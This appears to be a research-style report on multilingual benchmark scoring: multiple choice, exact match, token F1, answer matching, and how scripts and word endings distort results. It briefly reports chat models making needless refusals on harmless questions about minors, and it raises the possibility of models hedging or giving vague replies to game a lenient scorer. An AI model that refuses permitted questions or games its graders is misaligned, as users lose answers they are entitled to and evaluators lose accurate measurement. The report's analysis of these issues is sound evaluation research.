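INCLUDE and MILU take their questions from local exams, such as school, university and professional exams. INCLUDE covers 44 languages, and MILU covers ten Indian languages and English. Exam boards around the world use multiple choice for much the same reasons as benchmark makers, so there is a large supply of questions that already have options and an official key. Open-ended exam questions would also require marking schemes and people able to apply them.

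Such questions fit the local culture better, but they make it harder to compare languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 92.8% in Hindi and 91.7% in English on MILU, but the Hindi questions may have been easier.

Translated tests reach more languages because their makers can reuse the same questions and answer key for each new language. This explains how Wu and colleagues could find that 61.4% of the papers in their collection used untranslated data, while Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of the rows in their audit were translations from English. A translated dataset with 40 languages counts as one paper but 40 rows. When Uppadhyay and colleagues counted datasets instead of rows, only 35% were translations. For the least-resourced languages, native material made up only about 20% of the rows.

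### Scores for models that can barely write

A model that knows too little of a language to write a sensible sentence in it may still recognise the right option more often than chance. On Belebele, Bandarkar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for models without instruction training. The smallest model of the first Llama series, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 27.7% over all 122 variants, and larger ones reached 30.4%, 36.2% and 40.9%. If the models had had to write their answers, most would probably have scored close to zero in many of these languages, and the steady improvement with size would have been hard to see. This is a strong argument for multiple choice for developers of models for low-resource languages, who need to know early in training whether a change has helped.

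The lowest scores carry little information, though. On 900 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random will score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases, so a score of 27% in one language is no evidence of understanding.

The advantage also shrinks when the model has to write the letter itself. When Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the instructions for the chat version of Llama 2, the model scored below chance in around 25 languages, apparently because it failed to interpret them. A model that always replied with a valid letter would rarely score below chance.

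At the other end, four of the researchers answered about 30 English questions each and averaged 97.6% correct. Belebele can therefore distinguish models ranging from those that recognise a few words to those that read about as well as people.

### What developers report

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of 2026 call for stronger multilingual evaluation. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 releases and found that eight came without results on any multilingual dataset. Only one of the eight closed models in the sample came with a list of the languages tested. They include OpenAI's GPT among the releases with sparse multilingual evidence.

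When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it published a detailed breakdown of the model's multilingual performance by language. The results come from two multiple-choice tests, Global-MMLU and MILU. The table below shows accuracy on Global-MMLU. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro come from Anthropic's own runs, not from Google or OpenAI.

| Languages | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
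|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 93.1% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| 15 high-resource | 92.9% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| 14 mid-resource | 92.5% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| 12 low-resource | 89.4% | 87.2% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 81.3% |
| Swahili (low-resource) | 90.6% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Igbo (low-resource) | 88.1% | 85.3% | 80.8% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| All 42 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

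The five models score within 1.5 points of each other in English, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 11.4 points in Igbo. The differences between languages are smaller on MILU, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's lowest score was 87.0% in Malayalam, 4.7 points below its English score.

These models returned their answers in a structured format that software can read, and none of them had to write Igbo or Malayalam to be scored.

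### What averages near the ceiling can tell apart

These models were among the strongest in early 2026, and newer ones probably score even closer to the maximum. When scores cluster near the top, differences in the overall average are hard to interpret.

An average score doesn't show how a model performs in each language. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro both average 90.1% over the 42 languages, but GPT-5.2 Pro is 4.5 points ahead in Igbo and Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly ahead in the high-resource languages, so the average wouldn't help someone choose between them for users in Nigeria. If Gemini 3 Pro's Igbo score fell to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, its overall average would drop by less than 0.3 points. The average can also rise while the score in one language falls, as happened in Igbo between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

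Test settings can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower on Global-MMLU with reasoning off than with reasoning at maximum effort. The best and worst averages in the table differ by only 3.9 points, and the models did not all run with the same reasoning settings. On English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 reasoning tokens, and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. Some of Gemini's lead may come from this longer reasoning. But reasoning length can't explain all the differences in scores, because GPT-5.2 Pro used fewer tokens than any of the Claude models and still beat them in Igbo.

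Chance is a smaller problem. With about 14,000 questions per language, an English score of 93% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, so even a gap of 1.5 points is probably real. But some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions in MMLU, which a version called MMLU-Redux is meant to correct. If the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the subject is marked wrong, and a rise from 94% to 96% could partly come from a model learning to reproduce the key's mistakes.

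Breaking the results down by language is still useful. When a model scores 16 points lower in Igbo than in English on translations of the same questions, the developer knows there is a problem with either the model's Igbo or the translation. Comparing the five models on the same Igbo items helps to separate these two causes. A bad translation would lower every model's score, but Gemini 3 Pro lost only 6.3 points, so most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap probably comes from the model.

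There is also some evidence that different tests of this kind measure a common ability. Bandarkar and colleagues compared Belebele with XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Across 15 languages and three models, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.85. Both tests involve choosing from a fixed list, so this correlation is not evidence of how well the models write.

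### The cost of leaving out writing

The main drawback of multiple choice is that it covers little of what people use models for. Wu and colleagues studied user requests in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Writing tasks were the largest category in each language, at 30% to 45% of requests, though these figures may not hold for low-resource languages. Multiple-choice scores may still predict writing quality, but they found that benchmarks varied widely in how well they agreed with human judgments.

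Publishing a fixed answer key also risks putting the questions and answers into models' training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open models for this by having another model paraphrase each item nine times. A model that does clearly better on the original wording than on the paraphrases has probably seen the original. They flagged 1.7% of the combinations of model and language on Global-MMLU, 1.0% on INCLUDE and none on MILU. Chance alone would flag about 5% at their threshold, so these results give no sign of a widespread problem. They flagged 45.5% on the older MGSM, even though it requires models to write out their solutions, so a test's age seems to matter more than its format. The method may miss leaks in low-resource languages, where the paraphrases are likely to be worse.

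A tester could also drop the options and have a model check the written answer, as Chandak and colleagues prefer. Kreutzer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet explored this across languages. Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without the options. The tester would also lose the format's main practical advantage, because they would again need a judge that can read Igbo.

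## How exact match and F1 score short answers

When a question has no answer options, the scorer has to decide whether the model's own words are right. The simplest way is to have a program compare them with a reference answer. Most such programs follow the procedure that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) published with *SQuAD*, a reading test with 107,785 questions on passages from the English Wikipedia. The answer to every question is a span, a continuous stretch of text in the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

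### The scoring procedure

The program first normalises the output and the reference answer so that trivial differences don't count. Rajpurkar and colleagues ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Programs usually also lowercase the text, so "The Treaty of Rome." becomes "treaty of rome". These rules occasionally remove a real difference. Deleting punctuation turns 3.5 into 35, and deleting articles after lowercasing turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis".

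The program then computes one or both of two scores. Exact match is 1 if the normalised output is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, which falls when the output contains extra words, with recall, which falls when the output leaves words out:

precision = shared words / words in the output

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

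F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A model that copied the whole passage would have a recall of 1 but very low precision, so its F1 would be close to 0. Word order has no effect, so "Kenya beat Uganda" gets an F1 of 1 against the reference answer "Uganda beat Kenya".

A question can have several reference answers. For the questions used in testing, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers from other people. The program compares the output with every reference answer and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores over all questions, so each question counts equally, however long its answer is.

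### Three worked examples

None of the three outputs below is an exact match.

| Output | Reference answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Rome in 1957 | the Treaty of Rome | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |
| 25 March 1958 | 25 March 1957 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Precipitation falls because gravity pulls water droplets and ice crystals towards Earth once they grow too heavy to stay up. | gravity | 1/20 | 1/1 | 0.10 |

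The first output is correct but adds the year. After normalisation, all three words of the reference answer appear among the output's five words. The second output has the wrong year, but F1 treats the year as one word out of three. The third output is a correct sentence of 20 words, 19 of which lower its F1 score.

A person would mark the first and third outputs right and the second wrong, for an accuracy of 67%. The average exact match is 0% and the average F1 is 50%. F1 also gives the wrong date a much higher score than the correct sentence.

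### Questions without an answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions to SQuAD that the passages don't answer. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty, but the passage mentions only that the treaty banned the hunting of certain whales. On such questions, a model gets 1 on both exact match and F1 if it declines to answer, and 0 if it gives any other reply.

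This rule rewards a model that always declines to answer. Of the 8,862 test questions, 4,332 have no answer, so such a model would score 48.9%. The best system at the time had an F1 of 66.3%, only 17.4 points higher, while people scored 89.5%. When the researchers inspected 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions, they found that 7% did have an answer, and a model that answers one of these correctly gets 0.

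The 2018 systems declined to answer when they estimated that the probability of a question having no answer was above a threshold. A model that writes freely can decline in many ways, and the scoring program has to recognise them. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) uses a list of phrases drawn from models' replies, such as "I don't know", "N/A" and "None of the above". The list does not include "The passage doesn't name the treaty", although that is the best of these replies. A Swahili test would need its own list, perhaps starting with *sijui*, "I don't know".

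### Why the measures suited systems that copied

The early systems could only return a span from the passage, so they couldn't paraphrase. If their span shared words with the reference answer, they had usually found the right place, and most of the remaining doubt was about where the answer started and ended.

People also disagree about how much text to include in an answer. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against those of the others, exact match was only 77.0%, while F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from extra or missing words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", which have an F1 of 0.67. On the development questions, people reached an F1 of 95.4% when the answer was a person's name but 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. For verb phrases, exact match would penalise a model for choices on which careful readers differ.

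Partial overlap can also hide a serious error. *Enhancing Answer Boundary Detection for Multilingual Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives the example of a question about the suggested first dose of a drug. The reference answer is "50 to 100 mg" and the model answers "100 mg". The model's answer has an F1 of 0.67, the same as in the harmless disagreement about the monsoon. Such partial overlaps made up about 49% of the errors of XLM, an early multilingual model, on the MLQA reading test.

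The same work compares how far XLM's scores fell outside English on two kinds of test, after training on English data only. Exact match on MLQA fell from 62.4% in English to 27.3% in Hindi. Accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three options, fell only from 85.0% to 69.6%. After correcting the three-option task for chance, XLM's Hindi score was about 70% of its English score, compared with 44% on MLQA. A model's scores can therefore fall much more on copied answers than on multiple choice in another language, although some of the drop may come from how exact match treats Hindi word forms.

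### F1 in over 300 languages

*MultiWikiQA*, by Smart (2025), covers the most languages of any test of this kind, with about 1.2 million questions in 306 languages. Smart gave Wikipedia articles in each language to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote questions with short answers. A program kept only the questions whose answer appeared word for word in the article. Gemini then rephrased the questions so that a model couldn't find the answer just by matching words in the question to words in the article.

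Smart tested six fairly small models on the 261 languages with enough questions and reported F1. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, had the highest average, 55.8%. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.4%. These are the versions trained to follow instructions, and each prompt contained two solved examples. Two older models that can only mark a span in the text averaged 20.2% and 23.8%. Newer and larger models would probably do much better, but the differences between languages are informative:

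| Language | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| Swahili | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| English | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Hindi | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Igbo | 53.3% | 60.7% |
| Japanese | 47.4% | 41.5% |
| Khmer | 7.4% | 24.6% |
| Tibetan | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Both models probably read English at least as well as Welsh. Each language has its own articles and questions, and the Welsh ones may be easier, for instance if many of the articles follow a fixed pattern. The low Japanese scores are also suspicious, because Japanese has plenty of training text. Japanese is written without spaces between words, which can distort a score that counts words. The table is therefore better for comparing the two models within a language than for comparing languages.

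F1 is a sensible choice for *MultiWikiQA*, because the answers are copied spans and Gemini supplied only one per question. A model that picks a slightly longer span still gets most of the credit. It is less clear what a perfect reader would score. Smart had 156 people rate how natural questions sounded in 30 of the languages, and every language averaged better than "mostly natural", but Smart told them to ignore whether a question had an answer.

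### What changed when models wrote their own answers

A model that writes its own answer can be right but use different words from the reference answer. For example, the reference answer for Siti's new job is *mwalimu wa kuogelea* ("swimming teacher"). The answer *anafundisha kuogelea* ("she teaches swimming") shares only one word with it, so it gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.40. A model that replies "UN" when the reference answer is "United Nations" gets 0 on both.

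Testers can reduce this problem by listing more accepted answers, or aliases, and by telling the model what form its answer should take. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) do both in *MultiLoKo*, which has 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages on topics of local interest, such as a singer little known abroad. Unlike in *MultiWikiQA*, the model doesn't get the passage, so it has to know the answer.

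Hupkes and Bogoychev designed the questions for exact match. Each should have one short correct answer that won't change over time, and the answers average about two words. Reviewers checked that the list of accepted answers included all versions of a name, for example with and without "Prime Minister". Two more people then answered each question and could add equivalents, such as "four" for "4". If either thought the original answer was wrong, the question was removed. This process takes a lot of work and requires speakers of every language.

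The prompts, written separately for each language, specify a bare answer, such as a number, name or place. Many models instead wrote full sentences or put "answer is" in front of the answer. In Japanese, where an incomplete sentence can seem impolite, models often added the polite verb *desu*. The scoring program removes *desu* and the most common English additions, but it can't reduce every sentence to a bare answer.

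This shows in the results for models that Hupkes and Bogoychev tested in both a base version and a post-trained chat version. These are the average exact match scores over the 31 languages:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7% | 2.5% |

The difference between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 probably doesn't mean that chat training removed most of the model's knowledge. The prompts for the base versions included five solved examples, which show the required form very clearly, while those for the chat versions included none. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute part of the difference to failures to follow the instructions and to needless refusals, for example when a question was about someone under 18. They add that the chat versions sometimes gave a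 different answer.

Such a failure can be mistaken for evidence that a model learned certain facts only in the local language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24.2 points higher when questions were in the local language than when the same questions were in English, because it replied to English questions with long reasoning from which the program couldn't extract an answer. It scored only 4.8% on the questions originally written in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore left it out of their comparisons between languages.

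The other models' results are better evidence that knowledge doesn't carry over well from one language to another. For most languages, these models scored higher on questions in the local language than on the English translations. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average score, 34.4%. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both. The gap between its scores in its best and worst languages was 34.8 points, and GPT-4o's was 48.8. All these models date from 2024, so current ones probably score higher.

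*MultiLoKo* also includes translations of the English questions. For a single model and language, scores on the translated and local questions could differ by more than 20 points, but the ranking of the models, averaged over languages, stayed the same. A developer could therefore use the translated questions to find out which model is better overall, but the results could be misleading about which languages need work.

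Hupkes and Bogoychev also tried looser measures, including one that accepts an output if it contains the reference answer anywhere, and found no new patterns. This suggests their main comparisons don't depend on how strict exact match is. A containment test would give the 20-word sentence about gravity full marks, but it would also accept "1957 or 1958", so a model could gain by hedging.

### When each measure is appropriate

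Exact match suits answers with one accepted form, such as numbers, dates in a prescribed format and product codes. It also suits names if the list of aliases is complete. In these cases a small difference usually means the answer is wrong, so partial credit would be misleading. The tester should still check how normalisation treats decimal points and look at a sample of rejected outputs in every language. If many of them are right, the score partly measures how well the model follows the format.

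F1 suits spans copied from a passage when careful readers could disagree about where the answer begins and ends. It is a poor choice for dates and doses, where one word can decide whether the answer is right. It is also a poor choice for models that reply in sentences, unless the prompt or the software first isolates the answer. An average F1 of 60% could come from a model that is exactly right on 60% of the questions and shares no words with the reference answers on the rest, or from one that is slightly off on all of them, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right. Reporting exact match next to F1 helps to distinguish the two cases.

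Exact match suits mathematics problems such as those in MGSM, because the final number is either right or wrong. When the answer can be an expression, a program with rules for algebra can accept equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. But exact match doesn't measure the quality of the language in which the model explains its working. A model can score 90% in Swahili with solutions that are full of grammatical errors, or written entirely in English, as long as they end in the right number.

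### Answer matching

Answers can mean the same thing in different words, so the obvious remedy is to compare their meaning. In answer matching, the model under test answers the question without seeing any options. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. In the three worked examples, a good matcher would accept the first and third outputs and reject the wrong date.

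The matcher has an easier task than a model that has to judge an answer without a reference. It doesn't need to know when the Treaty of Rome was signed, only that 1958 is not 1957. Chandak and colleagues measured how much this helps. They used Scott's π, which corrects the agreement between two graders for the agreement expected by chance:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

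If p and q are the shares of answers that the two graders mark correct, and m is the average of p and q, the expected agreement is m² + (1 − m)². Correcting for expected agreement matters because a useless grader can agree with a good one most of the time. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and a grader marks everything correct. The grader agrees with the truth on 70% of the answers, but the expected agreement is 74.5%, so π is −0.18, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

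Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can establish which answers are right. These are the values of π for different ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Agreement with the rule-based program (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
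| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice by likelihood scoring of the option texts | 0.07 |

A very small model given the reference answer did much better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. In 85% of the disagreements in ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer by itself. Presenting one option at a time gave about the same overall accuracy as matching, around 50%, but the two methods often credited the model on different questions.

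Mathematics doesn't really need a matcher because rules can check the answers, so Chandak and colleagues also used questions with answers in words, from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. Two of the researchers graded about 800 replies from four models on each test, comparing them with the reference answers and using web searches and calculators where needed. The larger matchers, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run cheaply, came close. Models that judged without a reference answer did clearly worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

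Removing the options also made the tests harder. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested reached about 60%. Some models changed rank. Matching took no more compute overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options, and the extra text took more compute than running the matcher.

These results apply to questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without options. Selecting such questions removed more than half of the material, with especially large losses in law, history and psychology. The people who designed the comparison also graded the answers, though they have published their annotations. They didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that gives several answers at once. Training a model to score well on such a test might produce this behaviour.

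This evidence is also all in English, so it doesn't show whether a matcher can recognise paraphrases in Igbo. A tester could find out by having speakers grade a few hundred replies in each language and computing π, which takes far less work than grading every new model by hand. Even a matcher that passed this check would assess only whether a reply's content is right. It should accept *Siti kinawafundisha kuogelea* as an answer to the question about Siti's job, even though the verb has the wrong marker, because the meaning is clear.

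## Why the same answer scores differently across languages

Suppose a question asks where someone lives. The reference answer is "Helsinki", and the model answers "in Helsinki". The answer is correct, but its score depends on the language:

| Language and scoring | Output | Reference answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | in Helsinki | Helsinki | 0 | 0.67 |
| Finnish | Helsingissä | Helsinki | 0 | 0 |
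| Turkish | Helsinki'de | Helsinki | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese, split at spaces | 在赫尔辛基 | 赫尔辛基 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese, split by character | 在赫尔辛基 | 赫尔辛基 | 0 | 0.89 |

A model may answer with "in" and a one-word place name when the reference answer is the name alone. In English, "in" is a separate word, so one of the output's two words matches. Finnish and Turkish express "in" with an ending on the name, so a program that compares whole words finds no match. Chinese has a separate word for "in" (在) but no space after it, so a program that splits at spaces treats the output as one wrong word. If the name has four characters, a program that splits by character finds that four of the output's five characters match.

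The usual scoring program comes from SQuAD, an English dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that exact match and similar measures can measure quality poorly in languages whose words take many forms or have non-standard spellings, because valid answers can look very different from the reference answer.

### Text without spaces between words

Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Khmer have no spaces between words. If the scoring program splits text at spaces, most short answers become a single word, and F1 gives the same result as exact match. Siblini, Pasqual and colleagues found an early sign of this in *Multilingual Question Answering applied to Conversational Agents* (2019). They trained multilingual BERT on English SQuAD and tested it on French and Japanese translations. F1 was 15 points above exact match in French (76.7% against 61.8%) but only 2 points above in Japanese (61.8% against 59.9%).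 The gap depended on the language of the passage, from which the model copied its answer, and not on the language of the question. They suggest that Japanese tokens are larger units, which leaves less room for partial overlap.

Engländer, Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *M2QA*, measured the effect directly. Their test has 13,500 questions on German, Turkish and Chinese texts from three sources: stories, product reviews and news. They first scored the Chinese answers with the usual program, then replaced its splitting at spaces with jieba, a program that divides Chinese text into words. These are the F1 scores on answerable questions before and after the change:

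| Model | Stories | Product reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.1% → 8.8% | 0.7% → 8.8% | 39.7% → 41.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.6% → 51.4% | 27.5% → 43.1% | 33.5% → 48.5% |
| Aya 23 8B | 35.4% → 50.3% | 26.7% → 40.6% | 50.4% → 55.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 35.3% → 48.2% | 26.0% → 40.5% | 27.9% → 49.3% |

The models' answers were the same before and after the change. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 gained the most, 28 points on news. Before the change, Aya 23's F1 and exact match scores on stories and reviews were equal to two decimal places.

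XLM-R's very low scores on stories and reviews came partly from the scoring and partly from the model itself. This older model had learned from English data to return text with a space on either side. The Chinese news texts contain spaces, but the stories and reviews do not, and on those XLM-R either declined to answer or returned the whole passage. When Engländer and colleagues inserted spaces between the words of the stories, its F1 rose from 8.8% to 25.2%. Doing the same to the news texts lowered its F1 from 41.0% to 28.4%.

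Splitting by character is the main alternative to a word segmenter such as jieba. *JaQuAD* (So, Byun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a Japanese reading test. The paper argues that Japanese has thousands of kanji (characters of Chinese origin), each with its own meaning, so two unrelated phrases rarely share one by chance. In its example, the reference answer means "treatment problem of German residents" and the output means "self-determination for treatment problem". The two share five characters, only one of them by coincidence. The character F1 is 43.5%, close to the 44.4% word F1 of the English translations, but one example can't show that character F1 in Japanese and word F1 in English agree in general.

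Splitting Chinese text into words or characters changes the score. If the word segmenter jieba recognises the Chinese name for Helsinki, it splits the output into "in" and "Helsinki", and F1 is 0.67, as in English, instead of the 0.89 given by characters. A segmenter can also split a rare name differently in the output and the reference answer, so a correct answer loses credit. Some published Chinese scores use characters and others use words. *MLQA* (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2019), a reading test in seven languages, splits Chinese by character but keeps words in Latin letters whole. Palta, An and colleagues (2022) say in *Investigating Information Inconsistency in Multilingual Open-domain Question Answering* that they follow the same setup, but they use jieba.

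Spaces don't always mark the same unit across languages. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so *Hà Nội* counts as two words. If the reference answer is just the city's name, *ở Hà Nội* ("in Hanoi") gets an F1 of 0.80, while the English "in Hanoi" gets 0.67.

Another solution is to compare positions in the passage. In *TyDi QA* (2020), a model returns the positions of the first and last bytes of its answer, and F1 measures how much this overlaps with the stretch an annotator marked. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), for languages of West Asia and North Africa, still uses this method. Comparing positions requires no rules about words, spelling or punctuation, but it can give 0 to a model that finds the right name in a different sentence from the annotators. It also doesn't work for models that write their own answers.

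### Case endings and attached particles

Removing a fixed list of endings would not solve the Finnish case, because the name itself changes. *Helsinki* becomes *Helsingi-* before the ending *-ssä*, "in". Turkish keeps the name intact and puts an apostrophe before the ending, as in *Helsinki'de*. The usual scoring program deletes the apostrophe, leaving "helsinkide", which doesn't match "helsinki". If the program replaced punctuation with spaces, it would produce "helsinki de", and the answer would have an F1 of 0.67. This would help only with proper names, since Turkish doesn't use the apostrophe with ordinary nouns.

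Systems that copied from the passage were less affected by this, because they usually returned the same word form that the annotator had marked. Lewis and colleagues inspected answers from the early model XLM that did not exactly match the reference. Only 7% were acceptable answers that shared nothing with the reference, and the types of error varied little between languages. A model that writes its own answer uses a form that suits the question. *Helsingissä* is a natural reply to a Finnish "where" question, so current models probably lose credit for more correct answers in this way than XLM did.

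Hebrew attaches words such as "in", "to" and "the" to the front of the next word. "In the house" is the single word בבית, and "house" is בית. If one is the reference answer and the other the output, F1 is 0. The English equivalents get 0.67 once the program has removed "the". Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2025), in *HeQ*, a Hebrew reading test with 30,147 questions, therefore propose a more tolerant measure. It first computes how similar two words are:

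word similarity = 1 − (letters to insert, delete or replace) / (letters in the longer word)

"Museum" (מוזיאון) and "the museum" (המוזיאון) differ by one letter out of eight, so their similarity is 0.875. The program then finds the most similar word in the output for each word of the reference answer:

score = sum of these highest similarities / number of words in the longer answer

The measure is called token-level normalised Levenshtein similarity, or TLNLS. It would give "1921" a score of 0.5 against "1948", so the program uses ordinary F1 when more than half of either answer is digits.

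Cohen and colleagues tested TLNLS on pairs of correct answers to the same question, such as "house" and "the house", which a good measure should score highly. TLNLS averaged 0.73 on these pairs, and F1 averaged 0.58. They also tested it on 100 wrong answers, which should score close to 0. TLNLS averaged 0.09 on these, and F1 averaged 0.02. This second comparison favours F1 because the researchers had selected wrong answers whose F1 was below 0.1. That selection also leaves out wrong answers that share many words with the reference answer, so the test doesn't show how either measure scores them.

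Lemmatisation, a more thorough remedy, replaces every word with its dictionary form, so *Helsingissä* becomes *Helsinki* and gets full marks. The English answer scores lower because "in" remains as an extra word, while the Finnish ending disappears. Splitting off the ending as a separate unit would give 0.67 in both languages.

Cohen and colleagues decided against analysing word structure. Many Hebrew word forms are ambiguous, and choosing the right analysis takes context and a trained model, whose mistakes affect the score. A short answer offers little context to settle, for example, whether the Finnish word *kuusta* is a form of *kuu*, "moon", or of *kuusi*, "spruce". Lemmatisation can also erase a difference that matters. *Helsingistä* means "from Helsinki" and *Helsinkiin* means "to Helsinki", but both have the same dictionary form, so the scorer would accept either one in place of the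 other. A model that always used the wrong ending would also lose no points, which would make the score an even weaker measure of how well it writes Finnish.

### Articles, punctuation, digits and dates

SQuAD's scoring program removes only the English articles *a*, *an* and *the*. It therefore gives the German answer *der Rhein* ("the Rhine") an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67 when the reference answer is *Rhein*. In Hungarian, "the" is *a* before a consonant and *az* before a vowel, so the program removes *a*, which is spelled like the English article, but keeps *az*.

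The original program also removes only ASCII punctuation, roughly the marks on an English keyboard, so the full stops of Hindi (।), Urdu (۔) and Chinese (。) stay attached to the last word. "Delhi." counts as correct in English, but the same answer in Hindi, दिल्ली।, scores 0 on both exact match and F1.

For *MLQA*, Lewis and colleagues changed both rules. Their program removes every character that Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, classes as punctuation. It also removes articles in English, Spanish, German and Vietnamese, where they are separate words. With these changes, the German and Hindi answers above match exactly. Removing separate words doesn't help with Hebrew, where the article is part of the word.

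Digits and letters can also have several encodings. The year 1973 may appear in Urdu as ۱۹۷۳, and a program that compares characters finds no match between the two. Arabic and Urdu keyboards produce different codes for the letters *kaf* and *yeh*, although the letters look alike in many positions. *LEGAL-UQA* (2024), a test on Pakistan's constitution, includes an Urdu version of F1 that treats these variants as equal, converts the digits and removes combining marks, which in Urdu are mostly optional vowel signs. Removing combining marks would cause errors in Hindi, where they carry most of the vowels. Without them, दिन ("day") and दान ("gift") become the same string.

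Dates are hard to score because languages write them differently. In Finnish, 25 March 1957 is *25. maaliskuuta 1957* or *25.3.1957*. After the scoring program deletes the full stops, the second form becomes 2531957 and has no word or number in common with the first. A Thai answer may give the year as 2500, counted in the Buddhist era. The tester can specify a format, list alternatives or convert all dates to a common form. English tests also need some of these measures. In *Quasar* (2017), for example, people lost marks for answering "0" instead of "zero".

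### Spelling variants and answers in the wrong language

A foreign name often has several accepted spellings in another script. Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, when they gave models a question in one language and Wikipedia passages in another. A model might write "Sofia Kovalevskaia" when the reference answer is "Sofya Kovalevskaya", which gives an F1 of 0 because the two spellings have no words in common.

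Chirkova and colleagues propose comparing sequences of three characters instead. The program splits each word of the reference answer into all its three-character sequences (*sof*, *ofy*, *fya* and so on) and computes the share that also appears in the output. Nine of the 13 sequences in Kovalevskaya's name do, which gives a score of 69%. The metric measures recall but not precision, so extra words in the output don't lower the score. They wanted this because their models tended to answer in full sentences.

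They also read 50 answers by the model Command-R in each of three languages. This is how often they found certain problems that can make a correct answer score too low:

| Problem | Russian | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but with names in English | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct, but with another spelling of a name | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Incomplete list of reference answers | 5 | 11 | 1 |

French shares its alphabet with English and had almost none of these problems. So with the same model and the same questions, the measure misses more correct answers in some languages than in others. The numbers are small, but a difference of 11 to 1 in incomplete lists is unlikely to be due to chance.

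If the model replies entirely in English to a Russian question, the score can fall to 0 even if the content is right. This is fair if the test measures how well the model serves Russian users, but the score doesn't show whether the model used the wrong language or didn't know the answer. Chirkova and colleagues therefore also report the share of replies in the right language, as does *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

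### The Helsinki answers under other measures

The repairs are easier to compare when a wrong answer is included. The last row below is the Finnish word for Berlin:

| Output | Token F1, split at spaces | Character F1 | Three-character recall | TLNLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in Helsinki (English) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Helsingissä (Finnish) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Helsinki'de (Turkish) | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
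| 在赫尔辛基 (Chinese) | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Berliini (Finnish, wrong) | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.50 |

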